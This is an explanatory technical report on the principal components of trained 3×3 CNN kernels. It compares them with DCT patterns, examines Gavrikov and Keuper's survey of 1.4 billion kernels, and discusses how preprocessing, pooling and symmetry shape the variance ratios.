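# The principal components of trained 3×3 convolution kernels

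## Trained 3×3 kernels as points in nine dimensions

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers, most of which process only a small neighbourhood of pixels at a time. A layer's weights, the numbers that determine what it responds to, start out random. Training adjusts them until the network is good at its task, such as naming the object in a photograph. The weights are very often arranged in three-by-three grids called kernels, and a single network can contain more than a million kernels.

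Trained kernels differ from one another mostly along a few simple patterns: an average over the grid, gradients across it, and second differences. These closely resemble the patterns of the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression uses to encode images. Any nine linearly independent patterns can reproduce every 3×3 kernel, so the fact that DCT patterns can reproduce trained kernels is not evidence that those kernels have a special structure.

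### What a convolution layer computes

The input to a convolution layer is a stack of two-dimensional arrays called channels. For the first layer, these are usually the red, green and blue versions of the image, and for later layers they are the outputs of the previous layer. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes a kernel as sliding across one of these arrays. At each position, the layer multiplies each kernel weight by the input value underneath and adds up the products. The layer uses the same nine weights at every position, so a kernel that responds to a vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image.

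When a layer has several input channels, it applies a separate kernel to each and adds the results at each position. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with two input channels and 2×2 kernels. At the first position, one channel contributes 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19 and the other contributes 1×1 + 2×2 + 4×3 + 5×4 = 37. The output there is their sum, 56, and later layers receive only that sum.

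A second output channel needs a second set of kernels, and so on. The general formula, from PyTorch's *Conv2d*, a documentation page for a widely used deep-learning library, comes to this:

output(j) = bias(j) + Σₖ weight(j, k) ⋆ input(k)

Here weight(j, k) is the kernel that links input channel k to output channel j, and the star stands for the sliding multiply-and-add. Bias(j) is a learned number that the layer adds at every position in output channel j.

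So a layer has one kernel for every pair of an input and an output channel. With 256 channels in and 256 out, that makes 256 × 256 = 65,536 kernels and 589,824 weights. The 256 kernels that feed a single output channel form that neuron's full filter, which has 2,304 weights, and the layer has 256 of these. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 that turns up often in this literature, has about 1.6 million 3×3 kernels. (Depthwise convolutions are the exception. They apply one kernel to each channel separately and leave the mixing of channels to a following 1×1 layer, so 256 channels need only 256 kernels.)

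The literature uses "filter" and "kernel" inconsistently. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *CNN Filter DB*, use "filter" for a single 3×3 grid. In *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020), a filter is the whole three-dimensional stack, which yields one output channel. *On Correlation of Features Extracted by Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes "3D features" made up of "2D kernels", while *Dive into Deep Learning* applies "convolution kernel" even to the four-dimensional array of all the layer's weights. This report uses "kernel" for the 3×3 grid and "full filter" for the stack. The distinction matters because a kernel has nine dimensions and the full filter above has 2,304, and a regularity among kernels does not imply one among full filters.

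### Bases, coefficients and energy

Listing the weights of a 3×3 kernel row by row gives nine numbers, so the kernel can be treated as a point in nine-dimensional space. The raw weights are its coordinates along nine patterns, each with a 1 in one cell and zeros elsewhere. Any nine patterns can serve as a basis, provided that none is a linear combination of the others. Every kernel can then be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of these patterns, and the multipliers are the kernel's coefficients.

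The dot product of two grids is the sum of their cell-by-cell products. A basis is orthonormal if the dot product of any two different patterns in it is 0 and the dot product of each pattern with itself is 1. Orthonormal bases are convenient because each coefficient is the dot product of the kernel with the corresponding pattern, so it can be found without solving equations.

An orthonormal basis also lets us divide a kernel's energy among the patterns. Frija-Altarac and Toews (2025), in *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*, define this energy as the sum of the kernel's squared weights. The squared coefficients have the same sum, by Pythagoras's theorem in nine dimensions. Each pattern therefore has a share of the energy, and the nine shares add up to 1. When patterns overlap (have nonzero dot products), the squares no longer add up this way.

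### The nine cosine patterns

The DCT provides an orthonormal basis without training. Ulicny, Krylov and Dahyot (2020), in *Harmonic Convolutional Networks based on Discrete Cosine Transform*, build a bank of nine 3×3 filters from DCT-II, its most common variant. In one dimension, the pattern of frequency k has the values cos(π(2i+1)k/6) at positions i = 0, 1, 2.

For k = 0 that gives (1, 1, 1). For k = 1 the angles are 30, 90 and 150 degrees and the values are about (0.87, 0, −0.87), a multiple of (1, 0, −1). For k = 2 the values are (½, −1, ½), a multiple of (1, −2, 1). The constant vector takes an average, (1, 0, −1) takes the difference between the two ends, and (1, −2, 1) takes a second difference, which is zero wherever brightness changes at a steady rate. *A Unified Framework for the Mechanics of Information in Convolutional Neural Network Image Space* (Shukla and Toews, 2026) gives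 the factors that scale the cosine vectors to unit length, √(1/N) for the constant vector and √(2/N) for the others. For N = 3 the unit vectors are (1, 1, 1)/√3, (1, 0, −1)/√2 and (1, −2, 1)/√6.

To get the two-dimensional patterns, pick one vector to run down the grid and one to run across it, and multiply. Three choices for each direction make nine patterns:

| Down | Across | Rows of the pattern | Energy | What it measures |
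| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 9 | overall level |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 | 6 | left–right gradient |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 −1 −1 | 6 | top–bottom gradient |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 0 −1 / 0 0 0 / −1 0 1 | 4 | one pair of opposite corners against the other |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, −2, 1) | 1 −2 1 / 1 −2 1 / 1 −2 1 | 18 | left–right second difference |
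| (1, −2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 1 1 / −2 −2 −2 / 1 1 1 | 18 | top–bottom second difference |
| (1, 0, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | 1 −2 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 2 −1 | 12 | left–right second difference, top row minus bottom row |
| (1, −2, 1) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 0 −1 / −2 0 2 / 1 0 −1 | 12 | top–bottom second difference, left column minus right column |
| (1, −2, 1) | (1, −2, 1) | 1 −2 1 / −2 4 −2 / 1 −2 1 | 36 | centre and corners against the middles of the sides |

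Dividing each of the nine patterns by the square root of its energy makes them orthonormal. The patterns also correspond to derivatives of increasing order, for reasons explained later.

The sliding operation in these networks is strictly a cross-correlation, because a true convolution first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the two are interchangeable when the network learns the kernel. Rotation turns (1, 0, −1) into its negative and leaves the other two vectors unchanged, so each of the nine patterns either stays the same or changes sign. Neither affects its share of the energy.

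### The Sobel kernel in two coefficients

The Sobel kernel is an edge detector that Irwin Sobel and Gary Feldman presented in 1968, long before networks learned such things from data. It has (1, 0, −1) down the columns and (1, 2, 1) along the rows:

```
 1   2   1
 0   0   0
−1  −2  −1
```

Its energy is 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 12. The vector (1, 2, 1) is not one of the three cosine vectors, but it is a combination of two of them:

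(1, 2, 1) = 4/3 × (1, 1, 1) − 1/3 × (1, −2, 1)

The Sobel kernel is therefore 4/3 of the plain top–bottom gradient minus 1/3 of the pattern with (1, 0, −1) down and (1, −2, 1) across. The gradient has energy 6 and contributes (4/3)² × 6 = 32/3, while the higher pattern has energy 12 and contributes (1/3)² × 12 = 4/3. These add up to 12, the Sobel kernel's total energy. So 8/9 of that energy lies in the plain gradient, 1/9 lies in the higher pattern, and the other seven coefficients are zero.

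Dropping the higher pattern from the Sobel kernel leaves 4/3 times the Prewitt kernel, another classical edge detector, with rows 1 1 1 / 0 0 0 / −1 −1 −1. Both kernels detect the same edges in the same direction, but the Sobel kernel gives the middle column extra weight. Only an experiment can show whether losing a ninth of the energy in this way would reduce a trained network's accuracy.

### Principal component analysis

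The DCT basis is the same whatever kernels it has to describe. Principal component analysis (PCA) derives a basis from the kernels themselves. Gavrikov and Keuper, who ran it on a collection of over 1.4 billion trained kernels, proceed roughly as follows:

1. Flatten each of the n kernels into a row of nine numbers and stack the rows into a table X with n rows and nine columns.
2. Subtract from each column its mean. This removes the average kernel from every kernel.
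3. Find the unit-length pattern along which the centred kernels vary most, meaning that their dot products with it have the largest possible variance. That pattern is the first principal component.
4. Among the patterns orthogonal to the first, find the one with the largest variance, and continue until there are nine.

A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition, does the last two steps in one go. It splits the centred table into a product UΣVᵀ, where the rows of Vᵀ are the nine components v₁ to v₉ and the diagonal of Σ holds nine numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ₉. The variance along component i is σᵢ²/(n − 1). Its explained variance ratio is the share of the total:

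ratio(i) = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₉²)

To get a kernel back, add to the average kernel each component times the kernel's coefficient for it.

As an example, suppose each kernel has only two weights, and that across a large collection both weights have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance is 1.8 along the sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, and 0.2 along the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2. The ratios are therefore 0.9 and 0.1, whereas uncorrelated weights would give 0.5 and 0.5. Exact reconstruction takes two numbers per kernel in both cases, but the second number is usually small when the weights are correlated.

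No orthonormal basis concentrates variance more than PCA does. The first three principal components always account for at least as much variance as any three DCT patterns, so a fixed basis that comes close to the PCA figure is nearly optimal.

PCA ranks components by variance, which measures spread around the average kernel. Energy is measured from zero, so a pattern present in equal amount in every kernel can have a lot of energy but no variance. Large kernels also dominate the results. If the average kernel is near zero, multiplying a kernel's weights by ten makes it count about a hundred times as much. Gavrikov and Keuper avoid this in their study of kernel shape by first dividing each kernel by its largest absolute weight. When two components have equal variance, any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span are equally valid components. A pair of diagonal gradients in one analysis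 and a horizontal and a vertical gradient in another may therefore span the same plane.

### The baseline of one ninth

Nine principal components together reproduce any 3×3 kernel exactly, whatever the network learned, because any nine linearly independent vectors span nine-dimensional space. The nine DCT patterns do the same. Frija-Altarac and Toews note that a layer whose kernels are sums of all nine DCT patterns behaves identically to a standard convolution. Ulicny and colleagues count the same number of learned weights in both kinds of layer, nine for each pair of channels.

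What can be a finding about networks is how unevenly the variance is spread over the nine components, and for that there is a natural zero point. Suppose that the nine weights of a kernel are independent and that each has variance s². The dot product with a unit-length pattern v then has variance s²(v₁² + … + v₉²), where v₁ to v₉ are now the pattern's nine entries. The bracket equals 1, so the variance is s² in every direction, and each component carries 1/9 of the total, about 11%. Three components of such kernels carry 33% and six carry 67%. A report that six components explain, say, 90% of the variance has to be set against 67%. (The 1/9 in the Sobel example is a coincidence and has nothing to do with this.)

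Untrained networks match this baseline. By default, PyTorch draws each weight of a layer with 256 input channels uniformly between −1/48 and 1/48, independently of its neighbours. Frija-Altarac and Toews measured the DCT energy of randomly initialised kernels in VGG16 and found it spread evenly over the nine patterns. So if the kernels of a trained network have preferred directions, training produced them, at least when the starting weights were independent.

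In a finite sample the ratios are never exactly equal, and since PCA puts the largest first, chance alone raises the first above 1/9. For 65,536 random kernels, the first ratio is about 0.113 instead of 0.111. A first layer with three input and 64 output channels has only 192 kernels, and random weights typically give it a first ratio of around 0.15. Gavrikov and Keuper treat nearly equal ratios as a sign that a layer's kernels are still random, and they account for this sampling effect by making their threshold for randomness depend on the number of kernels in the layer.

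## Principal components of 1.4 billion trained kernels

The largest comparison of trained kernels with the one-ninth baseline is a survey that Gavrikov and Keuper presented in 2022 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Engineers often adapt a network trained on one kind of image, such as photographs, to another, such as X-rays, and the survey was meant to help them judge beforehand whether the two kinds are similar enough. Gavrikov and Keuper proposed comparing kernels instead of images, because kernels reflect the images a network learned from and are easier to obtain. They used PCA to place kernels from any network on a common set of axes.

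Across the whole collection, the first component accounts for 40% of the variance and the first three account for 70%. If the kernels had no preferred directions, these figures would be 11% and 33%. The percentages depend heavily on how the kernels are prepared before the analysis.

### The collection

Gavrikov and Keuper gathered 647 models, many of them from PyTorch Image Models, a public library of pretrained networks, and from RobustBench, a leaderboard for networks that resist deliberately misleading inputs. The models perform 11 tasks, such as classification, segmentation (labelling each pixel) and image generation, and were trained on 71 datasets. Of the 647 models, 355 were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

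Every model was converted to ONNX, a common file format, and the 3×3 kernels were extracted from its ordinary convolution layers. This gave 1,464,797,156 kernels from 21,436 layers, or about 68,000 per layer and 2.3 million per model. The set excludes transposed convolutions, which networks mostly use to enlarge an array. It includes depthwise layers, as the list of models shows for MobileNet v2, a small network for phones. The 7,232 kernels listed for it equal the total from its depthwise layers and its first layer.

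Some of these kernels come from networks with little practical use. Gavrikov and Keuper trained some of the models themselves on sets of very small images, such as CIFAR-10 (objects) and MNIST (handwritten digits). For most of these models, they deliberately chose networks far too large for the task, to see how excess capacity affects kernels. Their supplement gives training results for 89 such models.

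Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) published an earlier, smaller version of the survey, *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters*. It covered 524,563,289 kernels from 13,015 layers of 391 models, 264 of which were trained on ImageNet. Both surveys prepared the kernels in the same way and ran the same PCA, so the larger one extends the earlier one and is not an independent replication of it.

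Other researchers have looked for structure in trained filters. *Analyzing Filters Toward Efficient ConvNet* examined the convolution and fully connected layers of pretrained networks and used the analysis to build filter bases that need no learned parameters. Fukuzaki and Ikehara published *Principal Components of Neural Convolution Filters* in *IEEE Access* in 2022. Gavrikov and Keuper knew of no earlier systematic analysis on the scale of theirs.

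### From raw weights to components

Gavrikov and Keuper first divide each kernel by its largest absolute weight, so that only its shape counts. They leave all-zero kernels unchanged. For the Sobel kernel the divisor is 2, so its top row becomes 0.5, 1, 0.5 and its energy falls from 12 to 3. A Sobel kernel with weights a thousand times smaller gives the same result.

The next step is to subtract the average kernel. For the full collection the supplement lists its nine entries, which are, to three decimals:

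```
−0.043  −0.041  −0.045
−0.041  −0.036  −0.043
−0.044  −0.041  −0.045
```

This is nearly flat and close to zero, given that every scaled kernel has at least one weight of 1 or −1.

Singular value decomposition then yields the components, as in the previous section. Although the table has almost 1.5 billion rows, the components and their ratios depend only on 45 numbers: the variances of the nine weights and the covariances of the 36 pairs of weights. Two sets of kernels that share these numbers have the same components and ratios, however else they differ.

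### The nine ratios

Gavrikov and Keuper report the explained variance ratios for the full set to two decimals. The running totals below are sums of these rounded values, so they end at 1.01 rather than 1.

| Component | Explained variance ratio | Running total | Running total without preferred directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
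| 4 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Only the first three components each account for more than one ninth of the variance, the share each would have if all nine were equal, and the third barely does. The first has 3.6 times this baseline share. The last has less than a quarter of it but can still matter in some kernels. The first component's variance is 20 times the last's, so its coefficients are typically about 4.5 times as large. Some kernels will still lie mostly along the last component, although the ratio implies that they are rare.

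With so many kernels, chance cannot explain this unevenness.

The paper shows the components as small coloured grids and describes them mainly by how they compare across groups of models. The grids often look alike from group to group. According to the supplement, they differ mostly in order, sign and some noise, which it attributes to badly trained layers. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because its coefficients can change sign too. A change of order means that the same pattern carries a different share of the variance. These shares vary a good deal. The first component's share is 0.13 for GAN discriminators (networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones) and 0.53 for models trained on images of fractals.

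Gavrikov and Keuper also plotted the kernels' coefficients on pairs of components against each other, and these plots contain information that the ratios lack. They sort the plots into four types:

- In a "sun", the coefficients form a roughly Gaussian cloud. The authors expect this from layers without major defects, although kernels that have not finished training can look the same.
- In "spikes", the kernels pile up at a few places, so many of them have nearly the same shape.
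- "Symbols" are irregular figures with several peaks or an off-centre mass. The example in the supplement comes from a very large EfficientNet, an image classifier that first learned from 300 million images and then from ImageNet.
- In a "point", most coefficients sit near zero. The oversized networks trained on MNIST supply the example.

Two sets of kernels can have identical ratios and still belong to different types. One layer might contain only nine shapes, each repeated thousands of times, while another has no two kernels alike. If their 45 variances and covariances match, PCA gives the same result for both.

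### Entropy and the effective number of components

Nine ratios per layer are awkward to compare across 21,436 layers, so Gavrikov and Keuper condense them into one number, the Shannon entropy of the ratios:

H = −Σ ratio(i) × log₁₀ ratio(i)

H ranges from 0, when one component explains all the variance, to log₁₀ 9, about 0.95, when all nine explain equal shares. Ten raised to the power H gives an effective number of components, from 1 to 9. For example, three equal ratios and six zeros give H = log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 and an effective number of 3.

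The mean of H over all layers in the collection is 0.69, and 10^0.69 is about 4.9, so a typical layer has roughly five effective components out of a possible nine. (The 4.9 is calculated from the published average. It is the geometric mean of the layers' effective numbers, so their ordinary mean is at least as high.) Entropy declines with depth, and in some oversized networks it is near 0 in the deeper layers.

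A layer with an effective number of 5 may need more than five components to reproduce its kernels. If five of the layer's ratios are 0.2 and the other four are zero, five components reproduce the kernels perfectly. If the first ratio is 5/9 and the other eight are 1/18 each, the effective number is still 5.0, but the first five components carry only 78% of the variance.

A high entropy can identify layers that have learned nothing. Gavrikov and Keuper drew sets of 2 to about two million random kernels from a normal distribution, 1,000 times at each size, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropy at each size. Any layer above the curve counts as random. The threshold is 0.94 for a small first layer with 192 kernels and 0.95 for a layer with 65,536. The collection's mean entropy is 0.69, far below both thresholds.

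They found no comparable threshold at the lower end, where a layer has too little variety, and advise deciding case by case. Low entropy is harder to judge because it could come from a wasteful layer full of near-copies or from a useful layer that needs few patterns.

Applying the same formula to the nine ratios of the full collection gives an entropy of about 0.78 and an effective number of 6.0, compared with 4.9 for the typical layer. The two figures measure different things. The pooled ratios come from scaled kernels, while the layer entropy is defined without scaling, so large kernels count for more within each layer. The pooled figure also mixes layers, which tends to raise the effective number. If one layer contains only left–right gradients and another only top–bottom gradients, each has one effective component, but the two together have two.

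### How preparation changes the answer

A made-up example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose a network has two layers. One contains 10 kernels, all multiples of the left–right gradient, each with an energy of 100. The other contains 90 kernels, all multiples of the flat average pattern, each with an energy of 1. In each layer, half the multiples are positive and half are negative, so the average kernel is zero.

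| Preparation | Variance along the average pattern | Variance along the gradient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pool the raw kernels | 8% | 92% |
| Scale each kernel to energy 1, then pool | 90% | 10% |
| Divide each kernel by its largest absolute weight, then pool | 93% | 7% |
| Analyse each layer separately, then average the shares | 50% | 50% |

All four rows are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows where the weights' energy lies, the next two show which shapes are common, and the last describes the typical layer.

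**Scaling.** Dividing each kernel by its largest weight makes a kernel with near-zero weights count as much in the PCA as one that strongly affects the output. Gavrikov and Keuper call a kernel sparse if all nine of its weights are close to zero. In the average layer, 12% of kernels are sparse, but 56.5% of layers have fewer than 1% sparse kernels, while 9.9% of layers have more than half. In that last group, a scaled PCA mostly describes the shapes of kernels that contribute almost nothing to the output. Those shapes may be leftover noise or faint copies of useful patterns, so it is hard to predict whether they raise or lower the ratios.

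Kernels with large weights dominate a pooled PCA of raw kernels, and they are not spread evenly through a network. The average range of the weights in a kernel, from smallest to largest, falls with depth, though there are many outliers among the models, especially in the first fifth of the layers. The PCA would therefore lean towards early layers and towards models with large weights. Weight size is also an imperfect measure of a kernel's importance, because many networks follow a convolution with a normalisation step that rescales each output channel, which can make up for small weights.

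Dividing each kernel by its largest weight also makes smooth kernels count for more than jagged ones, because it leaves them with more energy. A flat kernel ends up with an energy of 9, a plain gradient with 6, and the finest of the nine cosine patterns (the one with 4 at its centre) with 2.25. In a hypothetical collection with equal numbers of all nine patterns, half of each with reversed sign, each pattern would carry 11% of the variance if the kernels were scaled to equal energy. If they were divided by their largest weights instead, the flat pattern would carry 21% and the finest 5%.

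The scaling may account for some of the unevenness in the survey, but probably not most of it. Even in this artificial collection, the first three patterns account for only 50%, against 70% in the real one. Random kernels stay at the baseline because scaling by the largest weight cannot create a correlation between independent weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The kernels from GAN discriminators were scaled the same way, and their ratios are nearly equal, all between 0.10 and 0.13.

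The earlier paper's appendix provides a partial check by repeating the comparisons between tasks, data types and depths on unscaled kernels. These comparisons describe how the coefficients are distributed, but they do not provide variance ratios for the full collection of unscaled kernels.

For this collection, centring the data by subtracting the average kernel makes hardly any difference. The average kernel has an energy of about 0.016, while every nonzero scaled kernel has an energy of at least 1. Even if one kernel in ten were all zeros, centring would remove less than 2% of the total energy. Nearly all of the removed energy lies along the flat pattern, so that pattern would have slightly more energy in an uncentred analysis.

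The effect can be much larger in a single layer. If all the kernels in a depthwise layer are similar blurs, the first component describes how the blurs vary, and the blur they share, which is the layer's most prominent pattern, may not appear among the components.

In a pooled analysis each kernel counts once, so wide layers and large models dominate the result. A layer with 512 channels in and 512 out has 262,144 kernels, 1,365 times as many as a first layer with 192 kernels. The first layer could have completely different components without visibly changing the pooled result. Likewise, the version of ResNet-101 in the collection has 2,371,776 kernels, as many as 328 copies of MobileNet v2. Although the survey includes depthwise kernels, they therefore have almost no effect on its headline figures.

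Pooling can also produce ratios that fit none of the layers. For example, pooling a layer whose kernels are all multiples of one pattern with an equally large layer of random kernels that has the same total variance gives a first ratio of 0.56 and an effective number of 5. The separate layers have effective numbers of 1 and 9.

Gavrikov and Keuper also compared groups of models after leaving out badly trained layers. They removed layers with an entropy close to the random threshold, and layers with both an entropy below 0.5 and at least 14% sparse kernels. They found no clear link between a group's share of such layers and how far its kernels differed from those of other groups. They suspect that their cut-offs explain this, since they took the 0.5 and 14% limits from averages in their own data. They also warn that raising the 0.5 limit makes groups look more similar and may discard layers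 that matter.

### Percentages from different papers

Because of these choices, percentages from different papers are rarely comparable. Frija-Altarac and Toews, for example, found most of the energy of VGG16 and ResNet50 kernels in the average and the two plain gradients. The survey's first three components carry 70% of the variance. Both results point to a few dominant directions, but the difference between the two figures is not meaningful, because they were calculated differently. Frija-Altarac and Toews measured energy from zero rather than variance around a mean, used three patterns fixed in advance rather than the best three that PCA finds for the data, and averaged over the layers of two networks rather than pooling kernels from hundreds.

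The baseline for three components also depends on the number of weights. It is 33% for 3×3 kernels, which have 9 weights, but would be 12% for 5×5 kernels, which have 25, and 0.13% for full filters with 2,304. Seventy per cent in three components would therefore be a far stronger result for full filters than it is for 3×3 kernels.

Comparisons between groups within the survey are more reliable, because every group went through the same preparation. Pooling is still a problem, because a group's ratios depend on which of its models have the most kernels.

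### Which networks the sample represents

Gavrikov and Keuper acknowledge that their sample is "biased against" classification models and natural images, but they evidently mean biased towards them, since 555 of the 647 models are classifiers and 557 learned from natural images. ImageNet supplied the training data for 55% of the models, down from 68% in the smaller, earlier survey.

The survey includes only one model each for plants, cars and thermal images. Some characteristics also always occur together. For example, all the handwriting models are oversized networks that the authors trained themselves, so if their kernels look unusual, the survey cannot show whether the cause is the handwriting or the excess capacity.

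The 647 models are also not independent of one another. They include 18 generators of the same design, called CycleGAN, which translate between pairs of image types such as horses and zebras. Each has 1,220,608 kernels, so together they supply about 22 million. Many of the segmentation and detection models contain a classifier as their main component. The collection is large enough to make sampling error in the pooled ratios negligible, but even another billion kernels from similar classifiers would not correct for the choice of models.

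The ratios therefore describe public image networks from around 2021 and 2022, mostly photograph classifiers, with each network weighted by its number of kernels. Weighting every model or every layer equally could give different ratios. The published data can be used to check this because the file, about 100 gigabytes, contains the unscaled kernels and records the model and depth each one came from.

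## Why the components resemble derivatives and cosine waves

The ratios in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey depend on how they prepared the kernels, but the shapes of the components vary less. Researchers describe these shapes as derivatives or as cosine waves, which are nearly the same on a 3×3 grid. Symmetry determines most of the remaining detail in the shapes, so they are fairly weak evidence that a network has learned anything. The variances along the components are better evidence, and they most likely come from the correlation between neighbouring pixels.

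### Cosines and differences on three points

Apart from scale and sign, the three cosine vectors (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1) are the standard weights for estimating a function's average, slope and curvature from three equally spaced values.

A three-entry vector that changes sign when reversed must have the form (a, 0, −a), so there is only one such direction. Vectors that stay the same when reversed have the form (a, b, a) and fill a plane. If one vector in an orthogonal basis for that plane is the constant (1, 1, 1), the other must be a multiple of (1, −2, 1).

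With five points, the two descriptions differ slightly. The first cosine wave is (0.95, 0.59, 0, −0.59, −0.95), while the weights for fitting a straight line are proportional to (2, 1, 0, −1, −2). Scaled to unit length, the two vectors still have a dot product of 0.996.

Gaussian derivatives sampled at three points give similar vectors. The Gaussian itself gives (a, 1, a), where a depends on its width. Its first derivative is a multiple of (1, 0, −1) at any width. Its second derivative has equal ends, so it lies in the same plane as the average and the second difference. The Gaussian and cosine families differ only in which two vectors they use from that plane, so components that match one family will usually come close to matching the other. This applies to the match between VGG16's components and Gaussian derivatives, discussed later.

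The two-dimensional patterns also estimate partial derivatives, so Shukla and Toews match the ten lowest DCT patterns with the partial derivatives up to third order.

### How much symmetry forces

The 45 variances and covariances that determine the components fill a 9×9 covariance matrix. The principal components are the eigenvectors of this matrix, the vectors it scales without changing their direction. Each eigenvalue is the variance along the corresponding component.

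A square grid has eight symmetries: doing nothing, three rotations, and four reflections. Suppose a population contains each kernel exactly as often as its rotated and mirrored versions. Individual kernels can still be lopsided, as long as left-leaning ones are as common as right-leaning ones.

Let C be the covariance matrix of this population and G the matrix that rotates a kernel by 90°. The rotation does not change the population, so GC = CG. If v is a component with variance λ, so that Cv = λv, then C(Gv) = G(Cv) = λ(Gv). The rotated pattern Gv therefore has the same variance as v. The same holds for reflections.

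Patterns that respond differently to a reflection are also uncorrelated. Say that a left–right flip reverses the sign of one pattern and leaves another unchanged. If a kernel has coefficients a and b for them, its mirror image has −a and b, and the products −ab and ab cancel. Sorting the nine dimensions by their response to all eight symmetries gives the following groups:

- Three dimensions are fully symmetric. One consists of the centre cell, one of the four side cells with equal weights, and one of the four corners with equal weights.
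- One pattern has the form x² − y², with rows 0 −1 0 / 1 0 1 / 0 −1 0. A quarter turn changes its sign, and flipping it left to right does not.
- One pattern has the form xy, with rows 1 0 −1 / 0 0 0 / −1 0 1. Both operations change its sign.
- Four dimensions are gradients, in two pairs. One pair uses only the side cells and the other only the corners, and each has a left–right and a top–bottom member.

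No other pattern changes under the symmetries the way x² − y² does, so x² − y² cannot mix with any other pattern and must itself be a component, whatever the kernels look like. The same is true of xy. The three fully symmetric dimensions can mix with one another, and a side-cell gradient can mix with the corner gradient of the same orientation. For example, the Prewitt kernel weights these two gradients equally, while the Sobel kernel gives the side cells double weight.

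The remaining freedom can be counted in angles. It takes one angle to specify two perpendicular directions in a plane, three angles to specify three in three-dimensional space, and 36 angles to specify nine in nine dimensions.

| Symmetry of the population | Sizes of the separate groups | Angles left free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 36 |
| Left–right flips | 6, 3 | 18 |
| Left–right and top–bottom flips | 4, 2, 2, 1 | 8 |
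| Flips and quarter turns | 3, 1, 1, and two pairs of gradients | 4 |

Full symmetry therefore fixes 32 of the 36 angles. The other four determine, for example, whether the main symmetric component is a flat average or has a bright centre.

The DCT basis does not fit this scheme perfectly. Frija-Altarac and Toews classify its left–right and top–bottom second differences as "mixed" because neither is purely symmetric. The sum of the two is fully symmetric, and their difference is three times the x² − y² pattern. PCA on a symmetric population can return them separately only if the sum and the difference have equal variance.

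Finding the x² − y² and xy patterns among the components is therefore poor evidence of learning. Adding all the rotated and mirrored copies to any set of kernels, even meaningless ones, makes both patterns exact components of the resulting set. Symmetry does not produce unequal eigenvalues, though. Random independent weights are perfectly symmetric as a population, and all nine of their eigenvalues are equal.

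### Where the symmetry comes from and where it fails

Training preserves a symmetry if the images have it. If a training run is repeated with every image and every initial kernel mirrored, all the intermediate arrays and updates are mirrored too, so the run ends with mirror images of the original trained kernels. The mirrored initial kernels are as probable as the originals because the software draws each weight independently from the same distribution. If mirrored images are also as common as the originals and keep their labels, mirrored trained kernels are as probable as the originals in every layer. This symmetry is exact only over many runs and approximate in a single network.

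The images are the weak point of the argument. Augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, usually flips photographs left to right but does not flip them upside down or turn them by 90 degrees. It therefore guarantees only the second row of the table, which leaves 18 angles free. Photographs have a sky and a ground, so horizontal and vertical gradients may not be equally common.

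Full symmetry holds only approximately for the survey's collection. It would make four of the nine components gradients, in two pairs with equal variance, but only two of the nine published ratios are equal, both 0.03. The ratios are not enough to tell which symmetry fails.

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, tested symmetry more directly. They averaged all the kernels in a layer and compared the mean kernel with its seven rotated and mirrored versions. After scaling the mean kernel K to unit length, they computed:

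S(K) = 1 − (1/14) × Σ ‖T(K) − K‖

The sum runs over the seven transformations T, and the double bars denote the length of the difference (the square root of its energy). A fully symmetric kernel scores 1, a plain gradient scores 0.31, and a kernel of independent random weights scores about 0.4 on average, so a moderate score is weak evidence of symmetry.

In VGG16 and Inception-V3, two ImageNet classifiers, the first layer was less symmetric than the others, and symmetry tended to rise with depth. An untrained VGG16 lacked this symmetry, which confirms that it develops during training. Alsallakh and colleagues also noticed that random left–right flips during training increased symmetry and that drastically shrinking a model reduced it.

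They suggest that symmetric kernels help classify objects and scenes, since rotating an object doesn't change its label. Two of their own cases fit this poorly. A VGG16 trained on house numbers had high symmetry in most layers, although a mirrored or rotated digit is often not the same digit. Another VGG16, trained to count heads, had low symmetry, although flipping a picture doesn't change the number of heads. Each case is a single model, so other features of its training could be responsible.

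Some asymmetry comes from how networks handle image borders. In ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier, the score drops sharply at certain layers where the kernel moves two pixels at a time. Networks surround each array with a border of zeros. When the array has an even width, the kernels in these layers reach the zeros only at the top and left, and they adapt to this imbalance. Training on images 225 pixels wide instead of 224 removes the imbalance, as does partial convolution, which treats borders differently.

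Alsallakh and colleagues retrained a segmentation network with partial convolution and checked how consistently it labelled pixels. After retraining, the share of pixels whose labels matched between an image and its left-right mirror image rose from 91.42% to 93.61%. Between an image and a shifted copy, the share rose from 95.42% to 98.06%. Segmentation quality hardly changed, with an overlap score of 60.7% against 60.5%. Partial convolution changes how the network handles image borders as well as its kernels, so the gain in consistency may not come from the kernels' symmetry.

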